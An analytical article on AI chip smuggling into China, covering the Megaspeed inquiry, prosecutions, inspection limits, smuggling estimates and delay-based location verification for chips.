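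BIS will now refuse applications to ship to Megaspeed by default. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would hardly affect Nvidia's chips, because most of them come from Taiwan and BIS had omitted a provision for foreign-made goods. BIS rejected this reading, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS's position is stronger, because Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made.

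The New York Times reported on 29 October 2026 that US intelligence officials had concluded the founder was a Chinese intelligence asset. CNN later described disagreement among officials about the evidence, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not reached a conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. China calls the accusation groundless. Outsiders can't weigh a classified judgement they know only from the press. If correct, it is a good reason to suspect the company, but it does not show where any chip went.

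### A count that came up 50,000 short

Bloomberg found in Malaysian and Indonesian customs data that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. When Nvidia tried to locate the hardware that year, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips, according to a later Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. The difference between the two figures implies that Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000. There are several possible explanations for the shortfall.

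| Possible explanation | Would it be lawful? | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The chips were in storage, waiting for a data centre | Yes | Serial numbers read in the warehouse |
| They were running at a site that Nvidia had not visited | Usually | Leases, power bills and a visit |
| Some arrived after the count, or appeared twice in customs data | Yes | Dated import entries matched to serial numbers |
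| Megaspeed sold them to another company in the region | It depends on the buyer | Sales contracts and a visit to the buyer |
| Someone shipped them to China | Not without a licence | Matching serial numbers found in China |

It is quite plausible that the missing hardware was in storage. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect. A company hurrying to beat that deadline could well have bought chips before it had anywhere to install them. Nvidia later told Bloomberg that it had visited separate warehouses and found the missing hardware. But it would not say how many servers it saw or when Megaspeed would install them, and it has an obvious interest in the hardware being accounted for.

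The published counts are also inconsistent. More than half of the 136,000 chips were Blackwells, so fewer than 68,000 were older models. Nvidia's teams reportedly saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres. Even if they had found every older chip, they would have catalogued at most a little over 70,000 chips, not 86,000. The figures most likely refer to different dates or sets of sites. The gap of 50,000 is therefore a rough figure, not a count of smuggled chips.

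There is newer evidence of diversion through Malaysia. After Bloomberg found a Blackwell server rack listed in Shanghai loan filings, the rack's manufacturer, Gigabyte, checked the serial numbers of servers found in Shanghai. Hospodářské noviny's *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji* reports that Gigabyte traced them to shipments it had made to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. The Shanghai company that pledged the rack has links to Megaspeed but describes them as ordinary business cooperation. This is strong evidence that some Blackwells went from Malaysia to China, but one such rack holds 72 chips, and the article does not identify the Malaysian customer as Megaspeed.

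The 2025 count is now out of date. In February 2026 a data-centre company owned by Bain Capital told its lenders that another tenant had taken over all 68.4 megawatts of capacity set aside for Megaspeed, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). That is enough power for about 40,000 chips, since a rack of 72 Blackwells draws roughly 120 kilowatts. Any Megaspeed servers in the building must have moved or changed hands. Nvidia would not say whether it knew of the change or had visited recently.

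### From $4.6 billion to $13.3 billion

Bloomberg's figure of $4.6 billion for Megaspeed's imports works out to about $34,000 for each of 136,000 chips, a believable price for an advanced chip and its share of the server's cost.

Reuters later reported a much larger figure, $13.3 billion, from company documents. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* lists equipment orders, customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans among the contents of those documents. One server could easily appear three times, if Megaspeed ordered it, a customer paid a deposit for it and a lender financed it. An order may also be for equipment that has not arrived.

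Two of the largest entries may overlap. One records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion that Alibaba's Singapore unit made for 615 computing systems, and the other records a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems. Both transactions amended an existing agreement to supply computing power, and both work out at about $3.45 million a system. If the 440 systems are among the 615, adding the two amounts counts them twice.

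So the $8.7 billion difference does not represent missing chips. Nor does the larger figure show that Bloomberg's was wrong, although Bloomberg's $4.6 billion is a minimum because it covers only two countries and stops in November 2025. The documents do not identify who used the computing power or show that any hardware went to China. They do suggest that the company's customers paid in advance, which would help explain how it could buy so much with so little cash. Advance payment is at least as consistent with renting chips to Alibaba, which many lawyers thought was legal at the time, as it is with smuggling.

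### Charges, pleas and convictions

The two departments said in their joint statement that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars.

The largest case concerns Super Micro. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged one of its co-founders and two other people with conspiring to divert servers through a company in Southeast Asia. The prosecutors allege that the scheme involved $2.5 billion worth of servers. They specify that about $510 million worth reached China, though more may well have. Commentators often conflate the two figures. For example, CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, an opinion article, describes the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled to Chinese customers.

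The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and Super Micro is not a defendant. Prosecutors did not name the Southeast Asian company. Bloomberg's sources said it was OBON, a Bangkok firm, and that Alibaba was one of the final customers, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). Alibaba told Reuters that it had no business ties with OBON or Super Micro and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres, 93.5 The Lloyd reported.

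Prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026, including an Nvidia manager. They allege that the group sent 74 servers to China and tried to send another 56, which the coast guard seized in May. The manager allegedly helped a Taiwanese infrastructure provider get Nvidia's approval to buy 130 servers, equal to the 74 and 56 combined. Prosecutors say the provider had neither the space nor the money for them, and that a Chinese entity paid. Nvidia says it found no indication that its employee knew of any diversion.

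The evidence is firmer for the 56 servers, which the authorities hold, than for the 74, which prosecutors still have to prove reached China. The Nvidia manager is charged with forgery and breach of trust because Taiwan has so far prosecuted chip smuggling under other local laws. A conviction would therefore establish dishonesty in the sale but not necessarily a breach of US export controls. Singapore similarly charged three people with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly misstating where servers would end up.

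In the Texas case known as Operation Gatekeeper, one defendant has pleaded guilty, while two others had pleaded not guilty and were awaiting trial when The Wire China reported on it. The ring tried to smuggle about 7,000 chips, and US authorities say they seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash.

| Case | Main allegation | Reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, New York | $2.5 billion of servers in the scheme, $510 million specified as reaching China | Three people charged; co-founder pleaded not guilty |
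| Taiwan | 74 servers sent to China, 56 more seized | Nine people indicted; case before a district court |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | Plan to smuggle about 7,000 chips | One guilty plea, two not-guilty pleas |
| Florida | 400 A100s sent to China; ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | Charges brought; government seeks forfeiture of the H200s |
| The 750-server order | Two attempted purchases, both failed | Three people in custody or surrendered in March 2026 |
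| Megaspeed | Suspected diversion | No charges announced |

Several of these cases include goods that never reached China, so adding up the headline figures would overstate deliveries even if every defendant were guilty. Fines are an even worse measure. Commerce says its penalties in export cases are 18 times what they were under the Biden administration. But according to Gerut's figures, most of the nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures BIS announced in the year to May 2026 came from Applied Materials and Cadence, whose offences involved chipmaking equipment and design technology, not AI chips.

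### What an inspection can miss

In an end-use check, inspectors compare the goods they find with those the exporter declared. The result depends heavily on how they choose which goods to inspect. Suppose an operator has bought 1,000 servers and moved 50 of them elsewhere. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the manufacturer's sales records and ask to see those servers. Each server picked has a 95% chance of still being there. With 20 picks, the chance that all of them are still there is about 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the inspectors have a 64% chance of finding that a server is missing. With 60 picks, that chance rises to about 95%.

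If inspectors choose which servers to check from those on the floor, they will find none missing, however many they check. Sales records matter a great deal to an inspection because without them inspectors depend on the operator to tell them which servers should be there.

Even a thorough inspection shows only where the chips were that day. In December 2025 the technology news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips that had passed inspection in other countries. According to Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), companies that develop server equipment had inspected the chips in data centres, after which someone dismantled the installations and shipped the chips to China. A second, unannounced visit might have caught this, but inspectors abroad need consent, and asking for it can warn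 the operator.

Operators can also deceive inspectors, as prosecutors allege the Super Micro defendants did. Sometimes the inspectors have a stake in the result. According to Notebookcheck, employees of Nvidia and Super Micro helped inspect the Taiwanese site where prosecutors say the servers would not have fitted. Chip companies also carry out many checks of their own. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) notes that Nvidia reportedly asked Super Micro and Dell in 2024 to verify that customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers. Such checks greatly increase the number of sites visited, but the inspectors may work for the company that sold the servers.

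An inspector also cannot tell who is renting a server by looking at it. To enforce the November 2026 rule, BIS will need customer contracts and usage records as well as site visits, and it will have to check that the named customer is not acting for someone else.

### BIS's staff and budget

BIS is small for this amount of work. Congress raised its budget by $44 million for fiscal 2026, to about $235 million, and provided for new export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027. Gerut writes that this would double the workforce devoted to export controls, which implies BIS has roughly 540 positions now. Its staff also process licences, write rules and police exports to Russia and Iran, so only a fraction of them can work on AI chips.

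The opinion article in CyberScoop contrasts the $122 million the government spent on policing export controls in 2025 with the $2.5 billion worth of goods in the Super Micro case. The comparison is a little unfair, because an agency can stop goods without spending as much as they are worth. But with so few investigators, the number of cases depends heavily on how many they have time to pursue. David Rybicki, a lawyer who specialises in such cases, told Gerut that most take years to develop and that current investigations probably won't produce indictments for several years. If BIS does double its staff, charges may therefore rise late in the decade even if smuggling has fallen by then.

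## Estimating the chips that nobody detected

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (29 April 2026) is the most detailed attempt to estimate the smuggling that tenders, customs records and court cases miss. Its central estimate is that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, which would be roughly a third of the computing power in China. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the upper end, smuggling would have supplied more than lawful imports and Chinese factories combined. The estimate excludes chips abroad that Chinese customers rent.

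Epoch AI estimates how many chips are smuggled into China in two ways. One estimate covers chips diverted from lawful supply chains outside China, and the other covers smuggled chips that dealers sell inside the country. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should be similar.

### From alleged diversions to a total

For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI compiled twelve cases from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The H100e figure is larger because many of the chips were Blackwells, and a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e in these figures.

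Two cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged computing power. The Super Micro servers make up about 141,000 H100e, and the chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed make up about 111,000. The other ten cases total roughly 30,000, and the smallest involves a college student and six A100s.

Epoch AI discounts the two large cases because many of the chips involved may never have reached China. It assumes that China received between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then assumes that about 80% of what remains is accurate, to allow for false or exaggerated reports. Finally, it divides the result by the detection rate, measured here in computing power instead of shipments.

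The following illustrative calculation uses rounded inputs and is much simpler than the actual model. It uses the midpoint of each discount, so it counts 75% of the Super Micro servers and half of the Megaspeed chips.

| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Super Micro: 75% of 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed: 50% of 111,000 | 55,000 |
| Ten other cases | 30,000 |
| Subtotal | 191,000 |
| After 80% reporting accuracy | 153,000 |
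| Total if the detection rate is 10% | 1.5 million |
| Total if the detection rate is 25% | 610,000 |
| Total if the detection rate is 80% | 190,000 |

At 25%, the result is about 15% higher than Epoch AI's median estimate for diversion (530,000), which is reasonably close for such a crude calculation.

The detection rate matters far more than the other inputs. Raising it from 10% to 80% cuts the estimated total to an eighth. If the rate stays at 25%, the total is about 790,000 if every missing Megaspeed chip went to China and about 435,000 if none did. At the same detection rate, varying the reporting accuracy from 61% to 94%, the range in the model, moves the total from about 470,000 to 720,000. Most of the uncertainty would remain even if investigators completely resolved the Megaspeed case.

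### Where the detection rate comes from

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI bases its middle value of 25% largely on detection rates for other crimes, citing 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate for chip smuggling than for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover that person's earlier deals.

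This is a fair point, but tax evasion is a doubtful comparison. A tax office has a file on most taxpayers and can audit any of them, whereas BIS needs another government's consent to inspect a warehouse in Malaysia. That suggests a lower detection rate for chips. On the other hand, large buyers attract attention, so investigators may find a much greater share of the smuggled chips than of the smugglers.

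In the illustration, a rate of 25% implies that about 460,000 H100e went undetected. That is more than four further schemes the size of Super Micro's after the discount, or about 190 orders of 2,400 H100s. It would be surprising if prosecutors and journalists had both missed four schemes that large, but much less surprising if they had missed that many medium-sized orders over two years.

Epoch AI gives two different ranges for the rate. The 90% interval is 10% to 80% in the main text, with a median of 25%, and 10% to 60% in a footnote, with a median of 24.5%. The footnote probably describes the model that produced the results. Other inputs in the model follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve whose median is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends. That formula gives 24.5% for the footnote's interval, matching its stated median, but 28% for the main text's. The discrepancy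 mostly affects the low end of the estimate. With the rounded inputs above, a rate of 80% gives 190,000 H100e and a rate of 60% gives 255,000.

Investigators could estimate the detection rate better by comparing two independently compiled lists of shipments. Suppose agents obtained a dealer's ledger of 40 shipments and already knew about ten of them. That would suggest a detection rate of 25%, provided the dealer was typical and the ledger did not come from the same investigation.

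### How a Monte Carlo simulation works

A calculation with one value for each input hides the uncertainty, so Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from the range the researchers consider plausible, then calculates the total. It repeats this thousands of times and sorts the results. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval is the range left after removing the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, describes a similar simulation as rolling dice 200,000 times.

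More rolls make the result more stable, but they add no information about smuggling. If the researchers chose the wrong range for the detection rate, all 200,000 rolls will draw from that wrong range. The interval therefore reflects how unsure the researchers are about their inputs, unlike a pollster's margin of error, which depends on the number of people sampled.

### Multiplying vendors by sales

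The resale estimate uses a method that Grunewald and Fist (2025) developed for the research group CNAS in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. They multiplied the number of vendors selling banned chips in China by the average number of chips each one sold.

The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and a search of three Chinese online marketplaces found a similar number. Grunewald and Fist reasoned that the true figure could be half or double that, and set a 90% interval of 38 to 150 vendors. They assumed sales of 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

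Multiplying the two low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips a year, and multiplying the two high ends gives 1.8 million. Both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but uncertainty grows quickly when one rough guess is multiplied by another. Middle values of about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor give 117,000 chips, fairly close to the published median of about 140,000 for 2024.

The range for sales is the weaker of the two inputs. Grunewald and Fist set the bottom of their range at about 200 chips per vendor a year, the average that news reports suggested. With 75 vendors, that would give 15,000 chips. They went higher because a few vendors seem to sell far more than the rest, and they cite single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. They are probably right that journalists miss some of the largest vendors. Still, most of the difference between 15,000 chips and 140,000 comes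 from their judgement about vendors nobody had counted.

Grunewald and Fist's marketplace search offers some support. They found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards. Where the seller gave a quantity, the average stock was about 1,200 chips for the server listings and 400 for the card listings. If the other sellers had similar stocks, about 98,000 chips were on offer. But they warn that some listings were probably fake, and that two dealers may have advertised the same stock.

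Epoch AI kept the range for the number of vendors in 2024 and widened it to between 20 and 200 for 2025, when fewer journalists were counting them. It also allowed for much larger vendors between April and July 2025, while the US ban on the H20 was pushing buyers toward smuggled chips. The Financial Times had reported that one vendor sold almost $400 million worth in that period. Epoch AI then raised the total to include buyers who import chips without a vendor, assuming that vendors handle about 82% of the trade.

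Epoch AI also had to decide how much the vendors' sales move together. If all 75 have the same good or bad year, the total varies proportionally as much as a single vendor's sales. If they vary independently, high and low sales largely cancel out, and the total looks far more certain than it is. The model combines a shock shared by the whole market with individual variation for each vendor.

### Two estimates that partly overlap

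| Epoch AI's estimate, through 2025 | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The closeness of the two medians is weaker support than it looks because the estimates share some evidence. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence. They make up only about 3% of the alleged H100e, but they seem to include the three large orders that Grunewald and Fist used to justify high sales per vendor. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the chips the Financial Times found on the black market may include some of the Super Micro servers. The agreement also depends on the assumed detection rate. With a median rate of 50%, the diversion estimate would fall to about 265,000, well under half the resale figure.

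Averaging the two estimates also makes the result look more certain. Epoch AI averaged random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. A very low draw from one is usually paired with a higher draw from the other, so extreme averages are rare, and the combined interval begins at 290,000, above the low end of either estimate. Epoch AI notes that averaging narrows the interval and raises the median.

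Averaging makes sense if both methods are sound and their errors are unrelated. If one of them may be wrong, picking one estimate at random in each run of the simulation would be better. Assuming lognormal curves and equal weights, this would give an interval of roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million.

Epoch AI divided its annual total for 2024 into quarters according to how many H100s Nvidia had made in the preceding quarter. The rise in smuggling that the quarterly figures show during that year is therefore an assumption.

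### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

ChinaTalk estimated that smugglers brought 452,000 H100e into China over 2024 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 193,500 to 1.345 million. It used the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025. The table gives the medians from Epoch AI's comparison.

| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
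| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

Over the two years, Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than the other two combined when counted in chips, but 47% higher than ChinaTalk's when counted in H100e. Most of that extra difference comes from assumptions about the mix of smuggled chips. Epoch AI assumes about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. ChinaTalk assumes fewer, although it also counts each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100e, which is too high if a third of them were A100s.

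ChinaTalk reused the CNAS result and Epoch AI reused the method, so the three estimates are not independent. If Grunewald and Fist set sales per vendor too high, all three are probably too high.

These estimates are also sensitive to single news stories. The Super Micro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if they made a concerted effort. Twenty months later, their median for the same year was eleven times as high, mainly because journalists had found much larger deals.

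Grunewald and Fist also modelled a second kind of smuggling, in which cloud companies serve as fronts. They assumed between one and ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending 40% to 99% of them to China. But they put the chance that this was happening on a large scale in 2024 at only 20%. Most of the computing power in the later case list comes from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, which both involve large regional buyers. If the allegations are true, such buyers deserve much more weight in a model of 2025.

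ChinaTalk estimated China's total computing power at 2.8 million H100e, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A colleague independently estimated the total from what Chinese models need for training and use, and reached nearly the same number. This agreement gives some support to the total but barely tests the smuggling estimate, because with no smuggling the total would still be about 2.35 million, well inside the total's interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

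### A check from trade statistics

Official trade figures offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a list of the group's work, summarises a September 2026 analysis which found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The purchase is legal for the Chinese importer, who therefore has less reason to hide it than the foreign exporter does.

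At the average price in the Super Micro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100e. This covers only one route, so it is compatible with the combined estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million for all routes. But two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. The importing country may record where goods were made, while the exporting country leaves out goods that were only passing through. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips. Epoch AI claims only that the gap is consistent with smuggling.

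### Nvidia's objections

For years Nvidia denied that its chips were being diverted in significant numbers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of diversion. In October 2026 a spokesperson said that "government and media have found insignificant diversion", according to The Business Times' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia chips were diverted to China, reversing denials*. Under oath on 1 December, Huang told members of a House committee that he did not deny reports of smuggling. Two days later he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, as Gulf News' *Nvidia scandal* reports.

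The October statement has some basis if "found" means proved in court. Of its twelve cases, Epoch AI cites a plea deal for only one, which involved 1,776 H100s. But most of the allegations have not yet been tested in court, so the number of proven cases is a poor guide to how many chips have already been diverted.

Huang has also argued that AI servers are too heavy to smuggle in large numbers. He told reporters in 2025 that a Blackwell system "is nearly two tons", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm on its own block*. That is roughly the weight of a full rack, and Bloomberg found such a rack in Shanghai. Nvidia's partners also sell Blackwells in much lighter eight-chip servers. Weight is also little obstacle to smugglers who use ordinary freight.

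Grunewald and Fist raise a better objection themselves. They concede that they focused on how large-scale smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated the difficulties, which would make their total too high. The same bias may affect the resale estimate that Epoch AI built on their work.

Whether the total is "insignificant" also depends on the comparison. The 660,000 H100e would be about 3% of the world's stock, but a third of China's. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, smuggling probably could not supply the millions of chips Chinese companies would need to come close to their largest American rivals.

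### New cases and the missing total for 2026

In November 2026 The Information alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped move about 240,000 chips into China, mainly H100s and H200s. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that Reuters could not verify this. That is more chips than in all twelve of Epoch AI's cases combined. It is also hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's count of Megaspeed's imports, which included fewer than 68,000 chips older than Blackwell, so most of the 240,000 would have to have come through other buyers.

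If the allegation is true and most of the chips arrived before 2026, very high detection rates are no longer believable. With the rounded inputs above, a rate of 80% would have left fewer than 40,000 H100e to discover after April.

In October, US prosecutors charged the owner of a computer supplier with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China. Outlook India reports that one shipment of 27 servers was worth about $7.6 million. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 chips if each server held eight. If all of those chips reached China, this would be the fourth-largest case in the April list.

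No comparable estimate for 2026 seems to exist yet. Epoch AI's list of work contained no newer smuggling total in late November. Extending the 2025 figure would be risky because conditions have changed in ways that could lower or raise the total. Licensed H200 sales should reduce demand for smuggled chips if Beijing lets the shipments in, and investigators have disrupted several large operations. But the November rule on remote access may cut Chinese companies off from chips they rent abroad, which would give them a new reason to smuggle.

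Seizures also don't establish how many chips went undetected, because they include only what officers stopped. Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers in June 2026 and another 30 in October. According to Outlook India, they attribute both seizures to the same suspected syndicate. Officials linked the group to five attempts, but have not disclosed where the October shipment came from or which country it was going to.

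## Checking a chip's location by signal delay and attestation

With delay-based location verification, a chipmaker or government could check a chip's location every hour without sending an inspector. A server at a known location sends the chip a message over the internet and times the reply. Signals have a top speed, so a fast enough reply proves that the chip is nearby.

The method is close to becoming policy. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to use software that can locate their chips. Three days later the Chip Security Act, a bill on the same subject, got the last approval it needed to go into the annual defence bill.

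AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* gives two reasons against using satellite positioning instead of signal timing: attackers can fake GPS signals, and the signals often can't get through data centre walls. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concedes that signal timing is much less precise than GPS but argues that it is harder to fake and still precise enough for export control.

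### From reply time to distance

Researchers call the timing server a landmark, because they know exactly where it stands. A check has four steps:

1. The landmark creates a random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.
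4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

The number has to be new each time, so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The conversion uses this formula:

maximum distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds about 100 km to the maximum distance.

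Suppose an exporter has declared that a chip is in Singapore, and a landmark there gets a reply from it in 2 ms. The chip is at most 200 km from the landmark, even if none of that time is subtracted for processing.

| Place | Rough distance from Singapore | Fastest possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 25 km | 0.25 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 310 km | 3.1 ms |
| Bangkok, Thailand | 1,430 km | 14.3 ms |
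| Nearest part of mainland China | 2,200 km | 22 ms |

The 2 ms reply rules out mainland China by a wide margin. Even over a radio link, which can carry signals at nearly the speed of light (300 km per millisecond), a reply from China would take almost 15 ms. But a chip in Johor Bahru could easily answer within 2 ms. The city lies just across a narrow strait from Singapore, in another country with its own licensing requirement.

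A careful verifier subtracts only the shortest time in which the chip could sign. Suppose a chip usually takes 30 ms to sign but can do it in 25, and the whole exchange lasts 32 ms. Subtracting 30 ms leaves 2 ms of travel and a limit of 200 km. But if the chip actually signed in 25 ms, the signal had 7 ms to travel and could have come from 700 km away. Subtracting the shortest time avoids this error, but it makes many honestly operated chips look farther away than they are.

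### Slow replies, borders and several landmarks

A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), a technical paper on identifying rented chips, describes round-trip time as one-sided evidence, because an operator can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than physics allows. A reply that takes 40 ms to reach Singapore is equally consistent with a chip in southern China and a chip in Singapore on a congested network.

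El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes a system that would alert the authorities when a chip licensed for Singapore starts responding with delays that fit a location in China. The alert would justify a phone call or a visit, but it wouldn't by itself be evidence of smuggling.

Repeating the test helps honest operators, because only the fastest reply counts. If each message has a one-in-ten chance of getting through without waiting in a queue, sending 50 gives a 99.5% chance that at least one does. Repetition can't remove the delay caused by a cable that takes a long detour, so in that case the verifier needs a landmark closer to the data centre.

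Using several landmarks narrows down the chip's location. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, a paper that supports the bill, describes a chip exchanging messages with a dozen or more servers in different places. The delay of each reply limits the chip to a circle around that server, and the chip must be somewhere inside all the circles. Researchers can also estimate the single position that best fits all the delays. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites work by Kohls and Diaz that does this with a standard optimisation technique.

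The best-fitting position is more precise than the overlap of the circles but easier to distort. It depends on slower replies meaning longer distances, and a dishonest operator can delay replies. Any delay the operator adds makes the circles larger and less useful, but they remain valid. The circles are therefore better evidence for enforcement, and the estimated position is mainly useful for deciding where to look first.

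The circle must be smaller for chips near a border. A 2 ms reply to a landmark in Singapore would rule out China, but Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to reply in less than 1.4 ms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests additional methods for users close to such borders.

### The signing key, attestation and fingerprints

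The signature ties the reply to one chip. Without it, the reply to the landmark would show only that some computer near Singapore had answered, which an office PC could do. Using a computer in Singapore to pass messages to a chip in China doesn't help, because the computer has to wait for the distant chip to sign, which lengthens the measured delay.

This method depends on the key staying inside the chip, because anyone who copied it could sign from another machine in the right place. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. Smugglers have physical access, so this is a serious weakness, although extracting keys from thousands of chips would presumably be much harder than extracting one.

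Attestation adds a signed statement from the chip about its identity and configuration, which typically includes the version of its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. A verifier compares the statement with the manufacturer's reference values. If they match, the device is a genuine chip of the declared model and nobody has altered the firmware. Checking the firmware also makes the timing more reliable, since altered firmware might sign at an unexpected speed. Attestation alone does not establish location, because a genuine H100 in Shenzhen can produce a valid statement.

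Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny physical differences left by manufacturing (a fingerprint) instead of by a key. They correctly re-identified up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests. El Español mentions an experiment that produced unique identifiers for H200s in a similar way. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* combines a fingerprint with a distance limit for rented chips whose users cannot access attestation. It claims weaker guarantees than a hardware key would give and treats the method as suitable for cooperative operators.

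Fingerprints are promising as a second safeguard, but a perfect score on a small test can't show that a fingerprint survives years of heat and wear, or that nobody can imitate it. Researchers would have to show both before a government could rely on fingerprints.

### Demonstrations and accuracy

Several people have shown that the basic exchange works. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s and earlier commercial uses of the technology. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, Dorsey (2026) cites H100 demonstrations as a reason to pass the Chip Security Act.

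Detailed results are hard to find, however. The number of landmarks, the typical error and the share of failed checks matter much more than the success of a demonstration. Testing a few chips on a good connection provides little evidence about how the checks would work for a fleet spread over a hundred buildings, each with its own firewall.

Even if only 0.1% of chips fail for innocent reasons, a verifier that checks 100,000 chips every day would give investigators 100 false positives a day. Waiting until a chip has failed for a week before investigating would remove most of the random failures, but not persistent ones, such as those caused by a new firewall that blocks responses from a whole building. One call to the operator might clear up thousands of these persistent failures.

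El Español reports that, according to a CSET analysis, such a system could hardly locate a chip to better than about 20 km, even in the best conditions. At 100 km per millisecond, 20 km corresponds to 0.2 ms of unexplained delay, which leaves almost no room for slow equipment or indirect cables, so the everyday error would probably be much larger. The system could still be accurate enough to tell Singapore from China, but even in the best case it would not reliably tell Singapore from Johor Bahru.

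CSET nevertheless recommends timing checks, combined with a small number of physical inspections. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen found that these were the two best ways to locate AI chips and that timing checks were the more cost-effective, according to a summary of their report on CSET's *export controls* page.

Inspections are needed because a chip that is switched off, in storage or disconnected can't respond to a timing check. Megaspeed's missing chips, for example, may have been in storage. Timing checks would have quickly confirmed which of the company's other chips were running in Malaysia or Indonesia, but they couldn't have distinguished boxed chips from chips that someone had taken to China and kept offline.

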